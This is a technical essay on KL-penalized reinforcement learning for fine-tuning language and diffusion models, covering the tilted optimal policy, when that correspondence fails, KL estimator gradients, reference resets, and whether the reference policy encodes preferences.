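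### Diffusion models

The same control framework also applies to image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small random steps until an image remains. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, ICML 2026) explicitly treats this process as a somewhat generalized linearly solvable MDP, citing Todorov's 2006 paper for the framework. The partly denoised image is the state, the pretrained denoising step is the passive dynamics, and fine-tuning reweights the pretrained transitions.

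A language model can compute its tilted probabilities by summing over a finite vocabulary. A diffusion model's next state is a point in a high-dimensional continuous space, and Yang and colleagues note that the optimal transitions are hard to sample from directly. They therefore use the solution to derive training methods. With examples of the desired outputs, they obtain a supervised objective. With only a reward for the finished image, they derive one method that weights training samples by reward and another that uses policy gradients and can include PPO.

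The tilting formula also shows what a fine-tuned model has to learn. Suppose that a pretrained step draws the next state from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and that $\log z$ is roughly linear with slope $g$ over the curve's width. Multiplying the curve by $z$ then moves its centre by $s^2g$ and leaves its width unchanged. The optimal step is therefore the pretrained step plus a push of $s^2g$ toward more desirable states, similar to the motor's push on the pendulum.

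Yang and colleagues use a relationship of this kind between the pretrained and optimal *score functions*, which give the direction in which an image's probability rises fastest. They freeze the pretrained network and train a small additional one to supply the control signal. The small network needs only the large one's intermediate outputs, so developers can use it without knowing the large model's architecture. Yang and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing ones in both supervised and reward-based fine-tuning, and used samples and trainable parameters more efficiently.

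## Conditions under which the correspondence holds

The tilted policy is the exact optimum only if the policy controls every transition, later rewards count in full, the penalty is the KL divergence over whole responses, and the reference stays fixed. Training must also come close to that optimum. Language-model fine-tuning often breaks at least one of these conditions, and the consequences depend on which ones it breaks.

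### Control over every transition

A model controls every transition when it writes a response by itself. If it also calls tools or talks to a user, they supply some of the text. Training can change how often the model runs a search, but not what the search engine returns.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference model takes each of two actions half the time. The safe action always gives $e^r=6$. The risky action gives $e^r=20$ or $e^r=1$ with equal probability. The expected reward is $\tfrac12\log 20$, about 1.50, for the risky action and $\log 6$, about 1.79, for the safe one.

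The policy can choose only the action, so the optimal policy weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward. The risky action gets a weight of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.47, and a probability of 43%. Tilting whole trajectories instead multiplies the probability of every outcome by its own $e^r$, which gives the risky action a weight of $0.5\times20+0.5\times1=10.5$ and a probability of 64%. The risky action also succeeds 95% of the time in the tilted distribution, but the policy cannot change its actual success rate of 50%. A policy that takes the risky action 64% of the time therefore scores 1.57 after the KL penalty, below both the 1.64 of the untrained reference and the 2.11 that the tilting formula predicts.

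Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, state the general solution for an environment with fixed transition probabilities $P$:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

Substituting $V^*=\beta\log z$ gives

$$z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\prod_{s'}z(s')^{P(s'|s,a)}.$$

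KL-regularized control evaluates an action by the geometric mean of the possible next states' desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Whole-trajectory tilting uses the arithmetic mean, which keeps the Bellman equation linear. The two means are equal if the action has only one possible next state or if all its possible next states are equally desirable. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is larger, so tilting overvalues the action.

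The error grows as the KL penalty weakens. Tilting assigns the risky action a value of $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is 1.61 at $\beta=10$, 2.35 at $\beta=1$ and 2.93 at $\beta=0.1$. The action's expected reward is 1.50 at every $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the assigned value approaches the action's highest possible reward.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) assigns each step a probability of being "optimal" that is proportional to $e^r$, then conditions on every step being optimal. This changes the environment's transition probabilities as well as the actions, which makes the resulting policy risk-seeking. Levine corrects this by holding the transitions at their true values and varying only the policy to find the distribution closest to the conditioned one.

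*Entropy regularized reinforcement learning using large deviation theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2023) studies the version of the problem in which the controller can also change the transitions. The solution does not change deterministic transitions, but it does reweight the starting states. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so reweighting prompts and answers together would shift probability toward prompts that are easy to answer well. RLHF avoids this because its objective keeps the distribution of prompts fixed and reweights the answers to each prompt separately.

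Developers could make the same error without writing down the formula, by sampling complete agent transcripts from the reference, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and training the model to imitate its own tokens in them. The model will learn the weight of 10.5, because transcripts with lucky tool results get most of the weight. Estimating $z$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over completions has the same flaw if the completions contain random tool results. A correct estimate averages $\log z$ over the possible results of each tool call, which requires several continuations from each result.

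Ordinary policy-gradient training with a KL penalty does not have this problem. The environment's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference, so they cancel in the log-ratio, leaving a penalty only on the model's own tokens. The optimal policy is then the one given by Hong and colleagues' formula, though its Bellman equation is no longer linear.

A calculator causes no difficulty because the text the model sends it determines its output. Nearly complete control may also be enough. Dvijotham and Todorov tested a grid world in which each move reached the intended square 90% of the time. They fitted a linearly solvable model, which assumes full control, to optimal behaviour in that world. The fitted policy performed 6% worse than the optimum on a small grid and 0.3% worse on a larger one. They offer no guarantee that the approximation works as well elsewhere.

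### No discounting

Many reinforcement learning methods use a discount factor $\gamma<1$, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Applied to text, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\gamma V(sa)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}\Big].$$

The maximization works as before, with $\gamma V(sa)$ in place of $V(sa)$. Setting $z=e^{V/\beta}$ gives

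$$z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,z(sa)^{\gamma}.$$

The unknowns are now raised to a power, so the equation is not linear. Dvijotham and Todorov observe the same about discounted control problems in general.

Discounting also prevents the intermediate desirabilities from cancelling. The optimal probability of a token is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,z(sa)^\gamma/z(s)$, and multiplying over a response with prefixes $s_1,\dots,s_{T-1}$ gives

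$$\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{z(y)^\gamma}{z(x)}\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}z(s_t)^{-(1-\gamma)}.$$

The probability of a response now depends on what else could have followed each of its prefixes. In the four-response example, *aa* and *ba* have equal rewards, so tilting leaves *aa* 2.2 times as likely as *ba*. With $\gamma=0.9$ the ratio rises to 2.4, because *ba* passes through a more desirable prefix. The probability of *bb* falls from 29% to 22%.

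Levine points out that discounting is equivalent to ending the process at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the action. The policy cannot influence when the process ends, so the desirabilities of continuing and ending are combined by a geometric mean, as are those of random tool results. If termination has a desirability of 1, this mean is $z(sa)^\gamma\times1^{1-\gamma}=z(sa)^\gamma$, which explains the power in the equation.

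In long texts, even a mild discount would greatly shrink distant rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 1,000 tokens away is multiplied by about 1/23,000. Brown and colleagues define their algorithm for any discount factor but always set $\gamma=1$ for language models.

### A penalty with the right gradient

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because that would require a sum over all possible responses. Training programs estimate it from sampled tokens. Let $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ for a token sampled from the policy. Three estimators are common:

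$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

$K_1$ is the log-ratio in the definition of the divergence, so its average is correct, but single values can be negative. $K_3$ adds $\rho-1$, which averages to zero under the policy, so its average is also correct, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. $K_2$ is slightly biased but accurate when the two policies are close.

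A correct estimate of the divergence does not ensure a correct gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes the value of the estimate for a given token and also changes which tokens the policy produces. The full gradient of an average estimate $K$ is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla K]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

If developers add the estimate to the loss and let software differentiate it, they get only the $\nabla K$ term. If they subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, they get only the $K\,\nabla\log\pi$ term. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) show what each choice optimizes. The training results below come from *A Comedy of Estimators*, which did not test $K_2$.

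| Estimator | Where it enters | Expected gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Correct gradient minus that of the opposite divergence | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | Loss | Gradient of the opposite divergence, token by token | Stable but less accurate |
| $K_2$ | Loss | Correct for a single choice | Not tested |

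The opposite divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies exchanged. (Researchers disagree about which direction to call the "reverse" KL, and these two papers use the term in opposite senses.)

Putting $K_1$ in the loss imposes no penalty and only adds noise to the gradient. Its average gradient is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one.

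$K_3$ in the loss does hold the policy near the reference, but by accident. Tang and Munos show that the whole effect comes from the added term $\rho-1$. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased, yet multiplies the strength of the penalty by the same constant. For a single choice, the optimum with this penalty is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

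where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This can differ greatly from the tilted policy. If we treat the four responses of the earlier example as a single choice with $\beta=1$, the formula gives *bb* a probability of 68%, whereas tilting gives it 29%. The opposite divergence is lenient about making a rare response common, but it penalizes heavily the near-elimination of responses that the reference often gives. If the reward for *bb* were 10 instead of 3, the other three responses would keep a total probability of 10%, compared with 0.2% under tilting.

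Using $K_3$ in the reward pushes some tokens' probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has a probability of 50% under the reference and training has reduced it to 1%, so $\rho=50$. $K_1$ is then $-3.9$, a bonus that helps restore the token, while $K_3$ is 45, a large penalty that makes it rarer still. For a single choice, the expected gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This quantity falls without limit as the policy abandons something the reference produces, so we should expect collapse.

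Another error can arise even when the gradient is right for each token. An early token affects which prefixes the model reaches, and so which penalties it incurs later, but summing separate token-level gradients ignores that effect. In the four-response example, the best policy starts with *b* 42% of the time. If training counts the later reward but ignores the later penalty when it adjusts the first token, the policy ends up starting with *b* 66% of the time. Tang and Munos say such token-level losses compute part of the gradient at best. They add that with $K_3$, the result does not match even part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence, because the prefixes come from the policy while the divergences are taken from the reference.

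These errors matter more the further the policy moves from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with $\beta=0.001$. At a given divergence from the reference, $K_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient earned similar rewards. They attribute this to the two directions of the KL divergence being nearly equal when the policies are close. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two starting much further apart. The $K_3$ loss reduced the intended divergence only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

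Shah and colleagues found larger differences on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. At 0.05, $K_1$ in the reward beat $K_3$ in the loss on average for both models, by the following relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | Science tests outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

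The advantage is larger outside the training domain for one model and inside it for the other, so the results don't clearly show that a correct gradient particularly helps generalization. The comparison also uses the same $\beta$ for both divergences without matching the policies' distance from the reference. The same $\beta$ can constrain a policy more tightly under one divergence than under the other, and accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose, so part of the gap may come from differences in the effective strength of the penalty.

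A separate test by Shah and colleagues gives better evidence that the missing part of the gradient matters. Qwen did better with $K_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, than with $K_3$ in the loss alone.

All of this assumes that the current policy generated the samples. Large training runs are often asynchronous, with a slightly older version of the model generating text while the newer one trains. None of the four configurations in the experiments then has an unbiased sequence-level gradient. In highly asynchronous runs, $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss both stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty, but this does not show that the policy was approaching the tilted one.

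### A fixed reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy and continue training. Suppose they solve each round exactly. Starting from $\pi_0=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, each round multiplies the last policy by the same factor:

$$\pi_k(y|x)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Resetting the reference to the current policy after each of $k$ rounds gives the same policy as a single run with the original reference and a penalty strength of $\beta/k$. The policy is still a tilted version of the original model, but the penalty for departing from that model is effectively weaker after every reset. In the four-response example, the probability of *bb* is 29% after one round, 89% after two and 99.4% after three. With enough rounds, almost all the probability is on the highest-reward responses.

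The recorded penalty does not show this drift because it restarts from zero at each reset. At the end of the second round, the policy in the example is 0.80 nats from its current reference and 3.14 nats from the original one. Measuring the total drift therefore requires keeping the original reference.

If the rounds use different rewards or penalty strengths, the exponents add, and the final policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\sum_j r_j/\beta_j)$, so changing the reward halfway through doesn't erase the earlier reward's influence. This formula is less informative when rounds stop early, because each new reference is then whatever policy the optimizer had reached, which need not be a tilt of the previous reference.

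Resetting after every update reduces the penalty to a limit on the size of each step, as in Ψ-learning.

### Reaching the optimum

A policy's score falls short of the maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so when $\beta$ is small, two policies with almost the same score can produce very different text. A policy that scores 0.01 below the maximum has a divergence from $\pi^*$ of $0.01/\beta$, which is 0.1 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 10 nats at $\beta=0.001$.

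For problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, we can calculate what the exact optimum would achieve. If the reference solves a problem with probability $p$, the tilted policy solves it with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=0.05$, the lowest nonzero penalty strength in the main experiments of Shah and colleagues, the tilted policy would solve 99.8% of the time a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts. Their main runs lasted 250 steps on 7,500 problems and generated at most about 43 responses to each. Such a run has almost no chance of finding a correct answer to that problem unless practice on other problems makes one more likely. The tilted policy maximizes the objective, but it is a poor prediction of the model that a short run with a weak penalty produces.

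The policy class can also exclude the optimum. Suppose a policy in the four-response example has to choose the second token independently of the first. The best such policy starts with *b* 42% of the time and writes *b* second 58% of the time. It scores 0.30, close to the optimal 0.32, but it makes *aa* only 1.4 times as likely as *ba*. The two responses have equal rewards, so the ratio should be 2.2. A restricted policy can earn nearly the full score while its log-ratios to the reference no longer reflect the reward. Restricted classes cause related difficulties in direct preference optimization.

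### The penalty in reasoning-model training

Classical RLHF comes closest to meeting these conditions. Ziegler and colleagues put $K_1$ in the reward by subtracting the log-ratio, and Shah and colleagues report that influential RLHF papers from 2020 and 2022 also used $K_1$. These systems generated single responses and kept the reference fixed during a run.

Training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, has moved away from that design. According to Shah and colleagues, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO proposed using $K_3$ and putting the penalty in the loss, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained the same way. Tang and Munos found similar losses in open-source training libraries and in the pseudocode of later papers.

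Other recipes remove the penalty. DAPO, an open-source system from 2025, omits it to allow more exploration and save memory. Prime-RL, a library for asynchronous training, also seems to have removed its KL loss. Results from Shah and colleagues suggest why this is attractive, since training without a penalty performed best in their code-reasoning test. They also cite asynchronous training in which regularly resetting the reference closed the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

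| Recipe | Treatment of the penalty | Optimum of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Classical RLHF | $K_1$ in the reward | Tilted policy |
| GRPO and DeepSeek-R1 | $K_3$ in the loss | Not the tilted policy in general |
| Periodic resets | Reference replaced during training | Tilted policy with strength $\beta/k$, if the penalty's gradient is correct and each round is solved exactly |
| DAPO | None | Any policy that always earns the highest reward |

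These examples show that all four approaches are in use, but not how common each is, particularly among companies that do not publish their methods.

Removing the penalty differs from making it very small. For any $\beta>0$, however small, the optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio between two equally correct solutions. At $\beta=0$, a policy that always writes the rarer one scores just as well. The pretrained model can still influence the result through the starting weights and the samples it generates early in training, but it no longer appears in the objective, so no term in the objective corresponds to passive dynamics.

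## What the reference policy says about preferences

When the objective includes a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on both the reward and the reference. One could therefore read the reference as a second set of preferences, which training adds to the ones people expressed. The argument for this reading uses two correct pieces of algebra and an assumption about how an agent without preferences would write.

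### A reward for likely text

The log-ratio in the KL penalty is a difference between two logarithms, so we can rearrange the RLHF objective for a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]+\beta H(\pi).$$

Here $H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y|x)]$ is the entropy of the policy, which grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The right-hand side replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus and adds $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ to the reward of each response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) splits the penalty this way for whole responses, and Rafailov and colleagues do it for each token.

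In the four-response example, with $\beta=1$, the modified rewards are as follows.

| Response | Reward | $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Sum | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.290 |
| *ab* | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.290 |
| *ba* | 0 | −1.71 | −1.71 | 0.130 |
| *bb* | 3.00 | −3.91 | −0.92 | 0.290 |

The optimal policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty strength therefore sets how much extra reward offsets a lower reference probability. If one response is a tenth as likely as another under the reference policy, it needs $\beta\log 10$ more reward to become equally likely under the optimal policy, which is 2.3 units at $\beta=1$ and 0.23 at $\beta=0.1$.

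The other piece of algebra goes from behaviour back to reward. For an objective with an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$ and no KL penalty, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives an optimal policy proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y|x)+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

If a policy is optimal for such an objective, the policy and $\alpha$ therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Treating the reference policy as optimal with $\alpha=\beta$ gives a reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, the same term as in the rearranged objective. On this argument, KL-penalized training maximizes the sum of two utilities, one from the reward model and one already present in the reference policy.

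Some recent work on reasoning models takes a similar view of pretraining. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a language model's logits solve a problem of inferring rewards from demonstrations, and calls the resulting reward "endogenous". *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a similar proof and concludes that pretraining implicitly constructs a reward function that characterizes the logical consistency of the training data.

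### Reference odds and human odds

For two responses to the same prompt, the normalizing constant in the tilting formula cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, $e^{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}$ is the odds that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. At $\beta=1$, the policy's odds of producing $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by these preference odds.

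Suppose a question has a correct answer and a popular wrong one. The reference policy gives the wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 20%, while people who compare the two choose the correct answer 75% of the time. The odds of the correct answer are 1 to 4 under the reference policy and 3 to 1 among people. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's odds are the product of these, 3 to 4, so it answers correctly 43% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the human odds are squared to 9 to 1, and the share of correct answers rises to 69%.

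*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives this identity and calls the gap between the policy's odds and the human odds a bias. Its standard is *preference matching*, which requires the policy's probabilities to be proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, the model should give the first answer 1.5 times as often as the second. The paper applies this standard only where the answer is a matter of opinion or taste. In the example above, a policy that matched preferences would still give the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

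To find which penalties produce a matching policy, the paper adds an unknown term $R(\pi(y|x))$ to the reward and requires the optimum to be proportional to $e^r$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $R+\pi R'=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$, where the left-hand side is the derivative of $\pi R$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ leaves

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add only constants to the objective, so the solution is an entropy bonus of strength one. A KL penalty with $\beta=1$ has the same effect only if the reference is uniform over all responses. The paper therefore treats a uniform reference as the unbiased one. Interpreting $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as a utility relied on the same assumption.

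### Uniform choice as a baseline

The entropy bonus is one of many baselines from which we could measure the reference's supposed utility. Let $\mu$ be any distribution that gives every response a positive probability. Adding and subtracting $\log\mu$ inside the log-ratio gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\mu}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

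The extra utility is $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ plus a constant if $\mu$ is uniform, and zero if $\mu$ is the reference policy itself. The objective and its optimal policy are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine how much of the reference policy reflects preferences. We have to decide separately what an agent with no preferences would do.

Uniform choice gives strange results for text. An agent with an entropy bonus and a constant reward picks every response up to some maximum length equally often. With the 50,272-token vocabulary of OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,272, so 99.998% of the agent's responses would be random tokens that run to the length limit.

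The preference-matching paper reports this problem in its experiments, which measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain about the next token. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,344 after training with the entropy bonus and about 7 after training with a KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48. The Llama policy trained with the entropy bonus cannot have been near its optimum unless the rewards were enormous. For a response of 100 tokens, a perplexity of 7 corresponds to about $7^{100}$ fluent texts, out of $32{,}000^{100}$ possible strings in Llama's vocabulary. The fluent texts would need about 840 more units of reward than the other strings to outweigh them.

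*On the Algorithmic Bias* then restricts the entropy bonus to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and applies the usual KL penalty to the others. Llama's perplexity stayed below 6 at the two higher of the three thresholds tested, but the method relies on the reference model's probabilities to determine which responses are meaningful. The restricted models also wrote longer responses, with Llama's averaging 207 to 256 tokens, compared with 108 to 131 under the plain KL penalty. Llama's responses grew longer as the threshold fell and the entropy bonus covered more responses. A uniform baseline should have this effect because there are more long responses than short ones, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

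The baseline also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a word is one token in OPT's vocabulary and three in Llama's. If every token is equally likely, the word has a probability of 1 in 50,272 under OPT's tokenizer and 1 in $32{,}000^3$ under Llama's. Two models that write the word equally often would then appear to assign it utilities that differ by about $20\beta$, only because their tokenizers differ.

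Even with one tokenizer, the log-probability of a single response is a poor guide to what the reference tends to write. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and the reference replies "No." once in a thousand times and otherwise writes a 300-token story. At a perplexity of 5, each story has a log-probability of about −483, while "No." has one of −6.9. The refusal's utility is about $476\beta$ higher than any story's, yet the reference writes a story 99.9% of the time because there are so many more stories than refusals that the entropy bonus makes up for their low individual utilities.

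### Splitting an answer into two wordings

A useful test of a baseline is to give one answer a second, equally good wording. If two answers, A and B, have equal rewards and reference probabilities of 50% each, the optimal policy gives each of them half the time. If A is then split into two wordings, each with a reference probability of 25% and the same reward as before, tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so they still add up to 50%.

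With a uniform baseline there are now three equally good responses, two of which express A. A's total probability rises from one half to two thirds, and with 99 wordings of A it would be 99%. An agent indifferent between the answers now appears to favour A strongly, only because A can be worded in more ways.

This creates a difficulty for preference matching as well. If 60% of people prefer A to B, and A has ten equally good wordings while B has one, a preference-matching policy makes each wording of A 1.5 times as likely as B. The policy matches human preferences for every pair of responses but gives answer A 94% of the time. A policy trained with a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ and a reference that divides its probability equally between the two answers, however many wordings each has, gives A 60% of the time. To build such a reference, someone would have to decide which wordings count as the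 same answer.

Weakening the penalty does not change either result. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that, in the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, a KL penalty lets the highest-reward options keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. With a uniform baseline, these options stay equally likely, so the number of wordings still matters.

The KL penalty passes the test only if the reference also splits A's original probability between its wordings. Suppose a new wording of A appears in the training text without replacing the old one, and a retrained reference produces each wording of A as often as B. With the KL penalty, A then gets two thirds of the probability, as it did under the uniform baseline. A duplicate wording doesn't change the result by itself, but the penalty carries over every proportion in the reference, including those that depend on how often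 people happened to publish something.

### Frequency and value

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a policy that someone, or some process, optimized for a reward. That condition is hard to check because every distribution satisfies the formula for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues' result that any language model is an optimal soft Q-function applies equally to a model with random weights. Similarly, an uncontrolled pendulum spends more time near the bottom of its swing as friction slows it. Describing this as a preference for low positions would predict its motion correctly, but nobody would infer that the pendulum wants anything.

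The proof behind the endogenous reward explicitly assumes that the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by experts, meaning that people wrote what they wrote because it was good. This is fairly plausible for supervised fine-tuning, where developers collect examples of good answers, but much less plausible for a web crawl. Korbak, Perez and Buckley start from the fact that language models reproduce offensive, biased, harmful and dishonest features of their training data, which is one reason for fine-tuning them.

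Some text is also common for reasons unrelated to its value. Bus timetables are more common than good poems because repeating them is useful, and popular errors are common because many people believe them. Even when each writer expresses a preference, the average may match nobody's. If half of all writers love cats and dislike dogs, and the other half feel the opposite, a model trained on their text will praise each animal equally often. Its log-probabilities would suggest an author who is indifferent between them.

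The rearranged objective still describes the penalty's effect correctly. Fine-tuning favours frequent text as if it were better, with a weight set by $\beta$. But this doesn't imply that the people who wrote the text thought it was better, or that developers should want the model to favour it. Whether developers should want this depends on why the penalty is there, and researchers have given several incompatible reasons.

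### A cost of deviating

In Todorov's control problems, the KL divergence penalizes effort and doesn't imply a preference for the passive dynamics. The pendulum's motor uses energy to push against gravity, whether or not the motion gravity would produce is desirable.

A language model has no obvious counterpart to the motor's energy. Sampling an unlikely token takes as much computation as sampling a likely one. If departing from the reference does harm, it must be harm of another kind, such as less fluent text or less reliable scores from the reward model. The KL divergence may measure that harm badly, because raising a token's probability from 1% to 99% adds about 4.5 nats whether the token corrects a spelling mistake or introduces a false claim.

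On this reading, a reference is wrong if the penalty applies to harmless changes or is too small for harmful ones. A model that often makes a particular mistake would be a bad reference by this standard, because the penalty would make the mistake harder to train away.

### A prior updated by the reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley propose that the reference is a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ represents the reward's evidence about each response. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this evidence and renormalizes, which gives the tilted policy. Training is then variational inference, a search for the closest approximation to the tilted policy among the policies the network can represent.

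Strictly, Bayes' rule requires $e^{r/\beta}$ to be proportional to the probability of some observation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley use the hypothetical observation that the policy is optimal for the reward, and they define its probability using the reward itself. This definition is consistent, but no one measured the resulting probability.

There is a case in which the evidence is an ordinary probability. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) considers a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reference supplies the reasoning $c$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$ then supplies the answer, the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ satisfies

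$$\log p(a^*|x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(c|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c|x)\big).$$

The right-hand side is a KL-penalized objective with $\beta=1$, in which the reward for a line of reasoning is the log-probability of the correct answer given that reasoning. Suppose the reference uses method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and that A leads to the correct answer with probability 10% and B with probability 80%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a correct answer came from B is $0.08/(0.09+0.08)$, or about 47%. If each method's probability of leading to the correct answer stays fixed, the optimal policy also uses B about 47% of the time.

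Outside such cases, $\beta$ determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. With Bradley–Terry rewards and $\beta=1$, the reward counts as much as one judgment from a person who picks the better answer as often as people generally do. At $\beta=0.1$, it counts as much as ten independent judgments of the same reliability that all agree. Developers rarely choose $\beta$ by asking how much evidence they have. Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on distribution matching, describe $\beta$ as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

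This view is useful in practice because it separates two kinds of failure. Developers can define the wrong target distribution, or define the right one and fail to approximate it. The average of reward minus the KL penalty detects only the second kind. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends this average for comparing training methods because it falls in proportion to the policy's divergence from the target. But a policy that exactly matches its target gets the highest possible score even if the target was built from a bad prior.

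Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that matching a distribution explains the success of RLHF better than maximizing reward does. They point out that maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes models collapse onto a few outputs, whereas methods that minimize the divergence from an explicit target work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for keeping the original model in the target. It doesn't show that the original model's probabilities are beliefs about which responses are good, because penalizing deviation from that model leads to the same target.

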